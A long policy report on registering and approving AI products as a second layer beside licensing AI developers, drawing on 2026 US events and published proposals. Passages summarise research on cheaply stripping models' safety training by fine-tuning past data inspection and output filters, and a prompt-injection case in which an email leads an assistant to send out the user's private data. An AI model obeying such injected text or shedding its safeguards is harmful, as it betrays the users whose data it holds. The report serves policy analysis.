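# Registration and approval of AI products as a complement to licensing AI developers

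## Developers, deployers and the kinds of official permission

Registration and approval are two ways for a state to control the products that companies build with artificial intelligence. A company registers a product by entering it in an official register before offering it to anyone. Approval is stricter, because a regulator examines evidence about the product and decides whether the company may sell it. Both differ from the better-known proposal of a developer licence, which an organisation would need before training or releasing a powerful AI model. A state can combine the two layers, so that the licence covers the model and registration or approval covers each product that other firms make from it. China already has a two-level system. The European Union has passed laws requiring checks on some products but does not license developers. The United States has no federal licensing law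 for AI, although its government held back several models in 2026.

### How one model becomes many products

A model is the trained AI system that others build on. It is usually a large language model, which produces text in response to text. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a proposal for regulating the most capable systems, uses the term "foundation models" for models that learn from broad data and that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The organisation that trains a model is its developer. The developer can offer the model through its own chatbot, publish it for anyone to download, or let other firms' software use it through an application programming interface (API), a connection over which a program sends text and receives the model's answer.

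Those other firms write standing instructions that go to the model with every request and set its role and the subjects it should avoid. They may also connect the model to their own documents, filter its answers, train it a little further on their own examples, and add their own name and screen. The result is an AI product, meaning an application, service or device that uses a model for a stated purpose and that someone offers to people or uses on them. With different instructions and data, the same model can power a homework tutor, a tool for drafting contracts and a program that sorts job applications. None of this takes much capital. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) lists the company's flagship model at $5 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and $30 per million output tokens, so a few developers can supply a very large number of product makers.

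A deployer is the firm or public body that offers an AI product or puts it to use. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it offers its own models to the public in ChatGPT. The EU's 2024 AI Act defines its terms more narrowly. Under the Act, a provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority. A company that sells a product based on someone else's model is therefore a deployer in the general sense but a provider under the Act.

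In a hypothetical case, a small firm sells clinics a chatbot that gives symptom advice. Patients describe their symptoms to it on their clinic's website. The firm has not trained a model itself. Its software sends each message, along with the firm's own instructions, to a licensed developer's model and shows the patient the answer. The firm and the clinics are both deployers in this report's sense, but in EU terms the firm is the chatbot's provider and each clinic is a deployer.

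### From notification to approval

A government that wants some hold on a product before it reaches the public has five main instruments. From the weakest to the strongest, they are:

| Form of control | Who acts | When | What the state can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | The company tells an authority about the product | Before launch or soon after | Nothing; it can only use its general powers later |
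| Registration | The company files an entry and the authority may check it | Before launch | An incomplete or false entry |
| Self-declared conformity | The company tests its own product against the law's requirements and signs a declaration | Before launch | Nothing in advance; it can demand the evidence later and order the product off the market |
| Outside certification | An independent body examines the product and issues a certificate | Before launch, often with later re-checks | The body can refuse the certificate; the state can refuse to recognise the body |
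| Approval | A regulator weighs the evidence and decides | Before launch | The product itself |

The ranking follows how much checking must happen before launch, but the state's power to refuse does not always increase with rank. A registrar can reject a bad entry, whereas under self-declaration officials may see nothing until something goes wrong. Self-declaration still ranks higher because the company must hold evidence that its product meets the law's requirements and must answer for that evidence if it is false. A register entry establishes only that a product exists and who is responsible for it. Real regimes often combine the forms. EU law calls both self-declaration and outside certification "conformity assessment" and can also require registration.

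Certification moves the judgement to a body that the company usually pays, which is a weakness, and the state then influences the outcome mostly by choosing which bodies may certify. Approval reverses the default by making it unlawful to sell a product until the regulator agrees, so delay keeps a product off the market just as refusal does. Many countries require this kind of approval for riskier medical devices.

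These names do not always describe how a scheme works. Registration works like approval if officials can keep asking for more before they accept an entry. A voluntary scheme can also become hard to decline if the government has some other way to penalize refusal, and much of the American argument in 2026 was about this.

Anderljung and colleagues drew on several of these forms in 2023, chiefly with developers in mind. They wanted registration and reporting to keep regulators informed about applications as well as models. They thought voluntary certification would probably not be enough without government backing. Their stronger options were an authority that could punish violations and a licence for deploying, and potentially developing, frontier models. They considered the right balance hard to strike, since a state can stifle useful work or move too slowly to keep up with the technology.

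### A firm, a model, a product or a use

Whatever form it takes, a permission also needs an object, and there are four candidates.

Permission for a firm depends on how the organisation is run, including whether it protects its models from theft, who has authority over safety, and whether it reports accidents. It can cover everything the firm does within the permission's terms. Permission for a model depends on what that trained system can do and how well its safeguards hold up, so each new model needs a new decision. Permission for a product covers the model and everything the deployer has added, including instructions, data, filters and the user interface.

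Permission for a use depends on the purpose, the setting and the people affected, so it can differ for the same technology. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists emotion recognition in workplaces and schools as a banned practice, but also includes emotion recognition among the high-risk uses, which are lawful under heavy duties. Regulators tend to consider product and use together by assessing a product for its intended purpose, which is the use its maker declares, so a program that passes as a tool for sorting CVs still has to be assessed separately as a tool for marking exams.

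A developer licence permits a firm to train and release an AI model. It does not cover what other companies then build with the model, or whom they build it for.

### Permission for developers at the end of 2026

No federal law in the United States requires an AI developer to hold a licence. The government has instead taken a series of executive actions, most of them in the summer of 2026. These began after Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in April that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves drugs and medical devices.

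President Trump took another course on 2 June. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could pick those partners together with officials. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This keeps officials from finding such a power in that section but leaves their powers under other laws unchanged, so it is narrower than the ban on the FDA approach that Tech Policy Press takes it to be.

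Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers. In a letter of 12 June it required Anthropic to obtain an export licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, and the export control had the effect of a recall. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government gave no specifics in the letter. The company understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It also said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but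 through a transparent statutory process.

The directive's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Commerce had not previously treated a model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its weights (the numbers that training produces) or its source code. Three of the department's advisory opinions had also led industry to believe that remote access to software was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside.

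On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, and at the end of the month it dropped the requirement altogether. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a post that "a license is no longer required" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). DW reported that the withdrawal came after Anthropic made commitments, including one to proactively detect and address security risks.

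While the controls were still in force, the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request to an American company before a launch. OpenAI agreed and opened a limited preview on 26 June, but said in the announcement that it did not think this kind of process should become "the long-term default". On 8 July, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) cited Axios in reporting that the White House had cleared the general launch after technical testing and talks with the company's executives.

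The administration finished the voluntary framework in August and showed it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Public knowledge of its contents comes from people who were briefed. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, excludes open models, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (13 October 2026) confirmed that the text was still secret after the summer.

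Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the arrangement "de facto licensing". In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime but argues that together the steps amount to one, because every developer has now seen what happened to Anthropic. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) similarly describes the MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff's bill to require approval before the release of an advanced model, as "in effect formalizing" what the administration already does.

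The GPT-5.6 episode supports them fairly well, since the company showed officials the model, held it back at their request and released it widely once they were satisfied. Still, the known cases involve only two developers over a few weeks, and no statute penalises a company simply for releasing a model without asking. Applicants for an ordinary licence also get published criteria and usually a way to appeal. Developers in 2026 had the burden of a licence with little of that protection, which is a large part of Conner's complaint.

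Six companies then signed an accord with the White House in September on internal controls and independent audits. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that it had no enforcement mechanism. In December the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that these pledges are also voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

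Congress had passed no such legislation by early December. Besides the MONITOR Act, Hashim and colleagues count two other serious bills, the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, and the FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but only the MONITOR Act would require approval for every covered release. California, New York and Illinois already have laws for frontier developers. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

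The EU's AI Act places duties on developers who supply general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation, and heavier duties on those who supply the most capable models. None of them needs a licence to release a model.

Almost all American activity concerns the firm and the model. Duball notes that deployers face no new federal rules, though lawsuits are a growing risk for them. The June controls affected deployers only as customers, when a model they were paying for stopped working.

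## The case for checking products as well as developers

The American measures of 2026 dealt with developers and their models. A second layer of control, such as the application licence that the campaign group ControlAI proposes for products built on licensed models, needs its own justification. The argument for it has five premises:

1. Harm depends on how and where people use an AI system, so a check on the model cannot show that a product is safe.
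2. Deployers can raise the risk by modifying a model, connecting it to other software or offering it to vulnerable people.
3. Developers cannot foresee or police everything that deployers do.
4. A check before sale prevents harm that lawsuits afterwards would not.
5. The state can tell risky products from harmless ones at an acceptable cost.

The claims about use, modification and developers' limits give a reason to hold deployers responsible for their products, but someone who accepts them could still prefer fines and lawsuits to a check before sale. The case for registration, and especially for approval, therefore depends on the claims about lawsuits and cost, which are harder to establish.

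### Use and setting

Anderljung and colleagues argued for controls on models in 2023, but they accepted that whether a model's output does harm can depend almost entirely on circumstances its developer cannot see while building it. The same copywriting skill can produce a company's internal messages or a propagandist's disinformation, and the same change to a photograph can be an artist's work with the subject's consent or harassment without it.

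Testers face the same difficulty. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, an essay from Stanford University by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, points out that tests before sale work best when they resemble real use, as crash tests do by copying the kinds of collision that happen on roads. A general-purpose model has no single task, so nobody knows in advance which uses to copy. The essay presents this as a reason to doubt that a state can license models well. It is also a reason to test products, because a product's stated purpose helps testers choose which uses to copy.

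For the hypothetical chatbot that gives symptom advice to clinics' patients, the developer's tests might show that the underlying model answers medical exam questions well and refuses to help with poisons. They would not show whether the chatbot, working under the firm's instructions, tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. They also would not cover its use in a clinic that leaves it to answer patients alone overnight.

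Some dangers hardly depend on setting, though. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, every product that exposes this ability is dangerous, so it makes sense to check the model once. Setting can also vary for a single product. Guha and colleagues note that AI systems may perform worse on people who differ from those in their training data, so a chatbot that works in a student clinic may fail in a practice full of elderly patients. A single approval covering every clinic would miss this, just as a check on the model would. If setting matters, the approval should limit where and for whom a deployer may sell the product.

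### What deployers can change

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) collects evidence that firms can make someone else's model riskier. It defines a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another organisation's model, either by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples) or by building software around it. The definition covers many deployers, as well as hobbyists who publish altered models without selling anything.

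One danger is that the change weakens the model's safeguards. Researchers have cheaply undone models' safety training while keeping most of their abilities. One team did this to GPT-4 through OpenAI's own API, evading both an inspection of the training examples and filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Another team found that fine-tuning on harmless data could also weaken the safeguards. That finding matters most for product checks, because a firm that has damaged its product by accident would probably want to know and has little reason to hide from a regulator.

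Deployers can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study of cheap improvements, such as giving a model a web browser or having it produce several answers and pick the best. The study expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. Most of the improvements were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and many to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The models in that study are now several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to how much a deployer could gain today.

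Connecting a model to other software creates a different kind of risk. Anderljung and colleagues describe an email assistant that receives a message from an outsider. The message looks harmless to the user but contains instructions that the model may follow, such as sending the user's private data elsewhere. The deployer created this risk by giving an unchanged model access to the user's mailbox. The chatbot firm would take on a similar risk if it let its chatbot open patients' records.

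A deployer may make a model riskier without any technical change, by using it in a different product. A chatbot that flatters people is a minor nuisance in an office tool but could be a serious problem in an app for lonely teenagers.

Williams and colleagues call verifiable examples of concrete harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce". They suggest that it is hard to prove a particular modification caused a harm, and that news reports tend to cover the misuse without asking whether someone had altered the model. They think it plausible that modified image models produced some of the pornographic deepfakes in the news but cannot confirm it. The laboratory results show what deployers can do, but they give little indication of how many products on sale are worse than the models inside them.

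### What developers can see

A developer that offers its model through an API receives every request and can cut off a customer. According to Williams and colleagues, many developers already say they monitor for violations of their terms, and some limit fine-tuning or test how their models behave inside other people's software. Little of this is possible once people download a model and run it on their own machines.

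The number of customers is one obstacle. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to 18,000 by the end of that year. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many apparently modified versions of earlier ones.

Even a developer with few customers sees only the text of conversations, not what happens afterward. It could see that a patient asked the chatbot about a headache and was reassured, but not that she collapsed the next day. The clinic might learn this, and the firm that built the chatbot might hear of it from the clinic. But the firm usually knows little about how the developer trained the model, and may not notice that its own changes have weakened a safeguard. Each party has only part of the information, which is a problem for any scheme that asks one of them to vouch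 for the whole product.

Closer monitoring would narrow the gap but leave patients with somewhat less privacy, because the developer might have to store their conversations for long periods. A developer held responsible for every use might also protect itself by forbidding whole categories of product, which would leave a private company deciding which medical tools may exist.

Developers cannot police every use, and the law rarely expects anyone to stop every misuse, but developers are better placed to catch some harms than others. Requests for help with weapons or hacking are often recognizable from the text, and the developer can look for them across all its customers at once. Advice that is wrong for a particular group of patients is usually harder to recognize from the text, so someone closer to the product has to look for it.

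### Lawsuits afterwards or checks before

Liability, the rule that whoever wrongfully causes harm must pay for it, also gives firms that expect to pay a reason to be careful beforehand. The legal economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four conditions that decide whether liability or regulation does better. Regulation does better when the authority knows more about the risk than the firm does, when the firm could not pay for the full harm, or when the firm might never face a lawsuit. The fourth condition is what each system costs to run.

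An example with invented figures shows how limited assets and the chance of avoiding a lawsuit can weaken a firm's incentive to prevent harm. Suppose the chatbot firm could pay nurses $60,000 a year to review its riskiest conversations, cutting the yearly chance of a fatal mistake from 4% to 1%. If a death counts as a loss of $5 million, the review prevents an expected $150,000 of harm each year, well above its cost. But the firm has only $1 million in assets, and there is an even chance that the family would never sue. Without the review, its expected payout is 4% × 50% × $1 million, or $20,000 a year. With the review, the payout falls to $5,000. The firm would be spending $60,000 to save $15,000, so it skips the review. Under a negligence rule, a careful firm pays nothing, but the saving would still be only $20,000.

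Chatbot firms differ, but a small software company could easily owe more for one death than it owns. Voluntary insurance does not solve this, because a firm has less reason to buy a policy when part of the premium covers losses it could never have paid itself. A law could make insurance compulsory, which is a serious alternative to approval for products whose main danger is an unpaid claim.

The chance of escaping a lawsuit also seems high. A patient who waited too long after a reassuring answer may never connect the delay to the answer, and her illness might have worsened anyway. Williams and colleagues add that plaintiffs know far less than developers about how a system works, which makes carelessness hard to prove. But Duball's 2026 reporting described lawsuits as a growing risk for deployers.

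Knowledge is the hardest condition to apply. The firm knows its own instructions and customers better than any official, but it does not know how the developer trained the model. A health regulator that received incident reports from hundreds of products might come to know more than any single firm about how symptom advice goes wrong, though a regulator starting from nothing would not. Administrative cost clearly favours liability, since courts deal only with cases in which somebody claims harm, while a regulator also has to process harmless products.

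For the chatbot, the ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit favour a check before sale, administrative cost counts against it, and knowledge could count for or against it. The result is different for a large bank whose software wrongly refuses loans, because the bank can pay and its records identify everyone it turned down. The four conditions can therefore be used to choose which products need a check, but they do not support checking all of them. Shavell observed that societies already tend to make a similar choice, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and directly constraining activities with significant hazards to health or the environment.

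A state can regulate AI products and also hold firms liable for the harm they cause. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) showed that neither is enough alone. Regulation falls short because officials lack knowledge about risk, and liability falls short because some injurers escape lawsuits or cannot pay. Using the two together is often best. A regulator could require a medical chatbot to recognise a list of emergency symptoms, and the prospect of a lawsuit would still push the firm that deploys it to fix faults that nobody had put on the list. This is a reason not to let approval shield a deployer from lawsuits.

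### Finding the risky products

A check before sale is worthwhile only if officials can direct it at the products most likely to be dangerous. Suppose 2% of AI products are dangerous, a review catches 80% of those, and each catch prevents $500,000 of harm. The average review then prevents $8,000 of harm. If a review costs $20,000, reviewing every product costs more than it saves, even before counting the delay to useful products. But if officials can use a cheap screening question to identify a group in which 20% are dangerous, the average review in that group prevents $80,000 of harm, well above its cost. These numbers are also invented, but any real scheme depends on the same comparison between the harm a review prevents and what it costs.

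Guha and colleagues doubt that governments can find good screening questions. Some proposals single out models by size or by the computing power used in training, but smaller models keep catching up with larger ones. Rules based on field of use, such as health care or criminal justice, avoid that problem but require officials to separate AI from older software. Hospitals have long used programs that help doctors choose a treatment, and it is not obvious which of these count as AI. Companies also adapt to the limits the law sets. When the United States banned exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell just below the limit. A chatbot firm could similarly describe its symptom advice as general wellness information.

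Regulators would also have to keep a register accurate and complete. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to report their results to a federal database. Guha and colleagues cite a study of a sample of trials in which almost 55% had broken the reporting rules. Late reports could bring penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials had been reluctant to impose them. An AI register would probably have more entries, and governments have few people who could judge them. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in 2022 went into public service.

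Medical devices provide the main evidence that a regulator can check AI products. By October 2022 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 500 devices that use AI, the first in 1995, so a regulator can make many such decisions. But most of those devices had narrow purposes, and the agency already had staff and procedures for judging medical evidence. Its record makes it plausible that a state can identify and assess risky products in a field it already regulates closely, but is much weaker evidence that a new authority could do so for AI products in general.

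### Rules that miss the harm

The Stanford essay argues more broadly that AI rules often suffer from "regulatory mismatch", meaning that a rule does not reduce the harm that prompted it. Its leading example is a 2023 study in which chatbots gave students information about pandemic viruses. Guha and colleagues found broadly similar pointers on Wikipedia, and argued that closer supervision of the laboratories that make genetic material might achieve more than licensing language models. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the comparison with Wikipedia is weak evidence of current risk. It is still worth asking whether the harm is specific to AI or reveals a gap in some other law.

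Product rules can fail in the same way. American employment guidance treats it as a warning sign when an employer selects a protected group at less than 80% of the majority's rate. Some makers of hiring software turned this threshold into a target, which they commonly met by removing information that correlated closely with race or sex. If that information includes the best predictor of job performance, the software passes the test but chooses worse candidates. Goals can also conflict. A regulator that wants proof of equal treatment needs data on applicants' race, which privacy rules may discourage the deployer from collecting.

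Mismatch should be easier to avoid for products than for models. A regulator who knows that a program sorts CVs can ask about hiring errors, but would have to guess at the harms of a general model. The objection still applies to a register that covers only AI. A symptom checker that follows a fixed list of questions can also miss a heart attack, and patients gain nothing from a rule that covers the chatbot but not the older program. It would be more consistent to regulate all symptom advice, whether or not AI provides it.

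One objection is that existing law already covers AI products. Guha and colleagues list at least eight American agencies with authority over them. Besides the FDA, they include the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for lending, the Department of Transportation for self-driving cars and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission for hiring. Guha and colleagues advise against creating a new AI regulator because it would have to take over these agencies' powers or coordinate with all of them, and would know less about each field.

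The argument that existing agencies already cover AI products is strong on who should do the checking, but weaker as a case against checking at all. The FDA can keep a risky device off the market until it has seen the evidence, but several other agencies mostly investigate after a product is in use. Saying that the law already covers a product may mean only that an official could punish the deployer later, which brings back the problems of firms that cannot pay and victims who never find out they were harmed. Where an agency already approves products before sale, a second AI approval would duplicate its work. Elsewhere, lawmakers could give the existing agency the power to check products in advance instead of creating a new regulator.

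Guha and colleagues would rather start with reports of accidents and other failures, so that officials learn which risks are real before writing detailed rules. Registration would help with this, by their own analysis. If two clinics report bad advice from chatbots with different names, the regulator needs a way to tell whether both chatbots are the same product. They also cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register. Their criticism therefore applies less to a light registration requirement than to approval, provided registration does not burden the researchers who discover many of the problems.

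### Duties on developers first

Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with firms that modify models:

| Option | Examples | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on the firms that modify models | Register the modification; test the modified model | The regulator can act directly against a risky change | The rules reach a large and varied group, and some members lack the access they need to find the risks |
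| Duties on developers | Test likely modifications; vet customers; cut off those who break the rules | Fewer firms to supervise, and many developers already do some of this | The regulator cannot act directly against the modifier, and many of the measures are impractical for downloadable models |
| No new regulation | Clarify who is liable; publish voluntary guidance | The regime stays narrow, and liability can cover risks that nobody foresaw | Firms may have too little reason to reduce the risk |

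They recommend publishing guidance now and including modification risks in any rules for developers. Governments should meanwhile watch for harm and add duties for modifiers only if those measures prove insufficient. They argue that developers tend to have more money and expertise than modifiers, and that rules for thousands of smaller firms would stretch both the regulator and the limited supply of people who can assess safety. They admit that a developer could get around the rules by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning it is not allowed to do itself.

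They also sketch what the later duties might look like. The duties would apply to a firm only if it modified a model that the law already regulated, and either knowingly altered the safeguards in a significant way or had some other reason to believe that the change could create unacceptable risk. The firm would then register the modification and show either that the risk had stayed acceptable or that it had taken effective measures against it.

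This order makes sense for dangers that come from a model's abilities. It does not settle whether products should be checked too, because Williams and colleagues leave out firms that use an unmodified model for a specific purpose, and much of the concern about products is about those firms. The symptom chatbot could run on an unmodified model with every safeguard in place and still give dangerous advice, yet the firm would probably have no obligations under their scheme. It is also unclear which firms are left out, since Williams and colleagues count prompting as a kind of modification and almost every deployer writes instructions for its model.

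If harm is as hard to trace to a modification as proponents of waiting for evidence say, governments could watch for years without learning whether modified models cause much of it. The proponents partly accept this point, noting that light duties such as registration could show regulators whether stricter ones are necessary.

### Harms that come before any product

Product checks can miss some risks, and those risks were the main subject of "Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety", a proposal that Anderljung and colleagues published in July 2023. At the time, many existing and proposed AI laws concentrated on sensitive uses such as policing and critical infrastructure. "Frontier AI Regulation" argued that such laws would miss some of the most serious dangers for three reasons: a model may have dangerous abilities that its developer has not discovered, its safeguards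 may fail after release, and it may spread quickly to people whom no regulator can reach. The paper's example of rapid spread was LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered to approved researchers in February 2023. Within a week, people had posted it on several public websites.

A model can be stolen even before its developer has released anything. A thief who uses it to break into computers offers no product and will not apply for approval. Developers also use new models internally and try them out on small groups before a wide release, so a model can affect the world before there is a product to register. Some models may never reach customers, because a developer could use a model privately to invent things and sell only the inventions. A product regulator would then see the inventions but not know about the model.

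For these reasons, Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a licence might have to cover development as well as release. To get one, a developer might have to protect its models against theft, record safety incidents and assess the risks before starting to train a new model. They pointed to similar American rules. The builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to test it, and most people who hold certain dangerous germs or toxins must register with the government and accept inspections, whether or not they sell anything.

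In 2023 they thought licensing would be excessive for the models of the time and would make sense only if models began to threaten public safety on a large scale, for example through exceptional hacking abilities. Anthropic's Mythos later had such abilities, and the June 2026 controls on it covered even the company's foreign staff, who could have used it without any product reaching the market.

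## How product approval would be tied to the developer's licence

A state that wants to license AI developers and also check their products has to decide how one permission depends on the other. Several published proposals contain partial answers, but most focus on models and cover products only briefly.

### Proposals that license the product

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a short paper for American policymakers, sets out the most explicit two-layer design, with three licences. A developer would need a training licence before using more than 10²⁵ operations (basic steps of arithmetic) to train a model, and would have to file plans for managing the model's risks and shutting it down. Cloud companies and data centres above a certain computing speed would need a compute licence and would have to know who their customers are. A firm that wanted to build a product on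 a licensed model would need an application licence and would have to declare its intended purposes and sectors.

Most firms would have to do little to get an application licence. Approval would be automatic for an application that was substantially similar to one already licensed and brought no significant increase in capability. Firms would still need any other permission required in their sector, so a medical product would need the medical regulator's permission too.

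ControlAI explains in a footnote that it included this licence because some members of Congress wanted to regulate AI sector by sector. It feared that an unscrupulous company could build a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval for only one narrow use. Suppose a model can plan hospital rotas and also break into computer networks. A health regulator examining the rota software would have no reason to test for hacking, and once it approved the software, the developer could offer the same model to everyone else as a government-approved product. Under the three licences, the developer would already have faced questions about the model's dangers, and each new use would need its own declaration.

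This works only if the declarations are reasonably specific. The paper sets no limit on how broad a purpose may be, so a developer could perhaps declare "general assistance" in every sector. ControlAI's versions for Britain and for other countries leave out the declaration and approve an application automatically unless it significantly upgrades the model's capabilities. The symptom chatbot adds no new capability, so it would pass, and nobody would review its medical advice unless another law required it. ControlAI's main concern is human extinction, and its application licence is mostly a check that nobody has made a licensed model more powerful.

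In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, the legal scholars Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) are more concerned with the people whom AI systems judge. They would make it unlawful to sell a high-risk system until its provider had shown a public authority that it was secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate and correctable. The licence would depend on the system's purpose. In one of their examples, researchers found that tiny tremors in people's mouse movements were associated with searches about Parkinson's disease. A health care provider could get a licence to use this link for early diagnosis, but a company that wanted to discriminate against people with the disease could not.

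Malgieri and Pasquale suggest starting with the largest companies, perhaps those whose systems affect more than a million people. They accept that even a small start-up that scores students can do serious harm, so they prefer to give small firms lighter duties rather than exempt them. Audits and renewals would catch companies that abandoned their promises after getting a licence. The symptom chatbot would face a real examination under this scheme. But one licence covers the whole system, so the firm would have to prove things about a model it did not train.

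### Proposals that work mainly through the model

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for an AI law. It calls for licensing companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The use of a model can therefore trigger the licence requirement, but the company that develops the model would have to hold the licence. Deployers would have lighter duties: in high-risk or consequential situations, they would have to tell people when AI was making a decision about them and offer a review by a human. For the chatbot, this might mean a notice on the screen and a way to reach a nurse, but no check on the advice itself.

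The Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future* supports a similar tiered system, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a later bill from the two senators that focuses on the most powerful models and would require government testing before they could go on the market.

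A register of models could also affect the firms that use them. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, propose that developers enter their most capable models in a national register before release and describe how they trained and tested each one. Developers would not have to meet any safety standard. Businesses using such a model would have to check that it was registered or risk a fine, much as American pharmacies must check that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription. A public database with a number for each model would make the check quick. McKernon and colleagues expect this to work best between businesses, because a phone maker or search company facing fines would demand a guarantee from the developer. The rule would cover which model a product uses but not what the product does.

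*Certified Safe* (2024), a report on approving frontier models, takes its procedure from the American system for certifying aircraft types. A regulator would have to authorise any training run above 10²⁶ operations. It would agree on a list of safety requirements with the developer, check the experiments meant to satisfy them, and then issue a "model deployment card" setting out the only conditions under which the developer could legally deploy the model.

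The scheme does not cover applications built on the model, but the card could still limit them. A developer whose model fails a requirement may ask to change the planned deployment instead of the model. For example, it might agree not to let customers fine-tune the model. Every firm that buys access would then have to work within that limit, even though the regulator had never dealt with the firm.

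The FRONTIER Act, a 2026 American bill, has no separate rules for AI products. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), its duties would fall on developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and on the independent bodies that would assess the largest developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, so a firm that builds a chatbot on another company's model is normally outside its rules. A firm that fine-tuned a frontier model might still count as a developer, because the threshold includes computing used for later modifications.

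States could add the missing layer of product approval. The bill would stop them from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but would let them regulate deployers and users. A state could require approval for medical chatbots, for example, while the federal government supervised the underlying models.

### Using only licensed models

The simplest way to tie product approval to the developer's licence is to require that products use only licensed models. The firm would put the model's licence number in its application, and officials would reject the application if the number was not valid. China already has a working version of this rule, under which a product can be registered if it uses a model that has completed its own filing. Developers could also enforce the link by refusing customers whose products are unregistered. For the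 symptom chatbot, compliance would take the firm a few minutes, and the health regulator would not have to investigate whether the underlying model can help someone make a pathogen.

Developers need a licence only above a certain amount of computing, which ControlAI sets at 10²⁵ operations and *Certified Safe* at 10²⁶. A strict rule that every model must come from a licensed developer would ban all models below the threshold, including harmless ones, because their developers never had to apply. McKernon and colleagues avoid this by requiring the licence check only for models that qualify for the register.

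Whether a product needs approval should depend on its use, as Malgieri and Pasquale propose, and not on whether its model is licensed. The application licence covers only products built on a licensed model, so a symptom chatbot built on a small, unlicensed model would not need one. Patients using it would face the same danger, or a greater one if the small model knew less medicine. The eligibility rule can then require only that the model have any licence the law requires for models of its kind.

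Officials would also need to know the licence's conditions. If a deployment card prohibited fine-tuning and the chatbot firm had fine-tuned the model anyway, the model's number would be valid but the product would still be unlawful. Officials could not detect this from a register that listed only names and numbers.

### Reusing the developer's evidence

Product approval would be prohibitively expensive without some reuse of model test results. Suppose, using invented figures, that testing a model for dangerous abilities costs $2 million and that 1,000 products run on it. Repeating the tests for every product would cost $2 billion, whereas testing once and letting every deployer cite the result would cost $2 million, or $2,000 per product.

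How much of the developer's evidence a deployer can cite depends on what the deployer has changed. The chatbot firm could rely on the developer's evidence about protection against theft. If it had not altered the model or its safeguards, it could also rely on the developer's evidence about weapons or hacking. It would still need its own evidence that the chatbot recognises an emergency.

*Certified Safe* includes two rules that would help to determine which of a model's test results also apply to products built on it. First, after fine-tuning a model, the developer would repeat a large representative sample of the earlier tests. Second, testers would try to draw out the model's worst behaviour using the methods its future users will have, including fine-tuning if customers could do it. Results from tests on fine-tuned versions would apply to many more products than results from the unmodified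 model.

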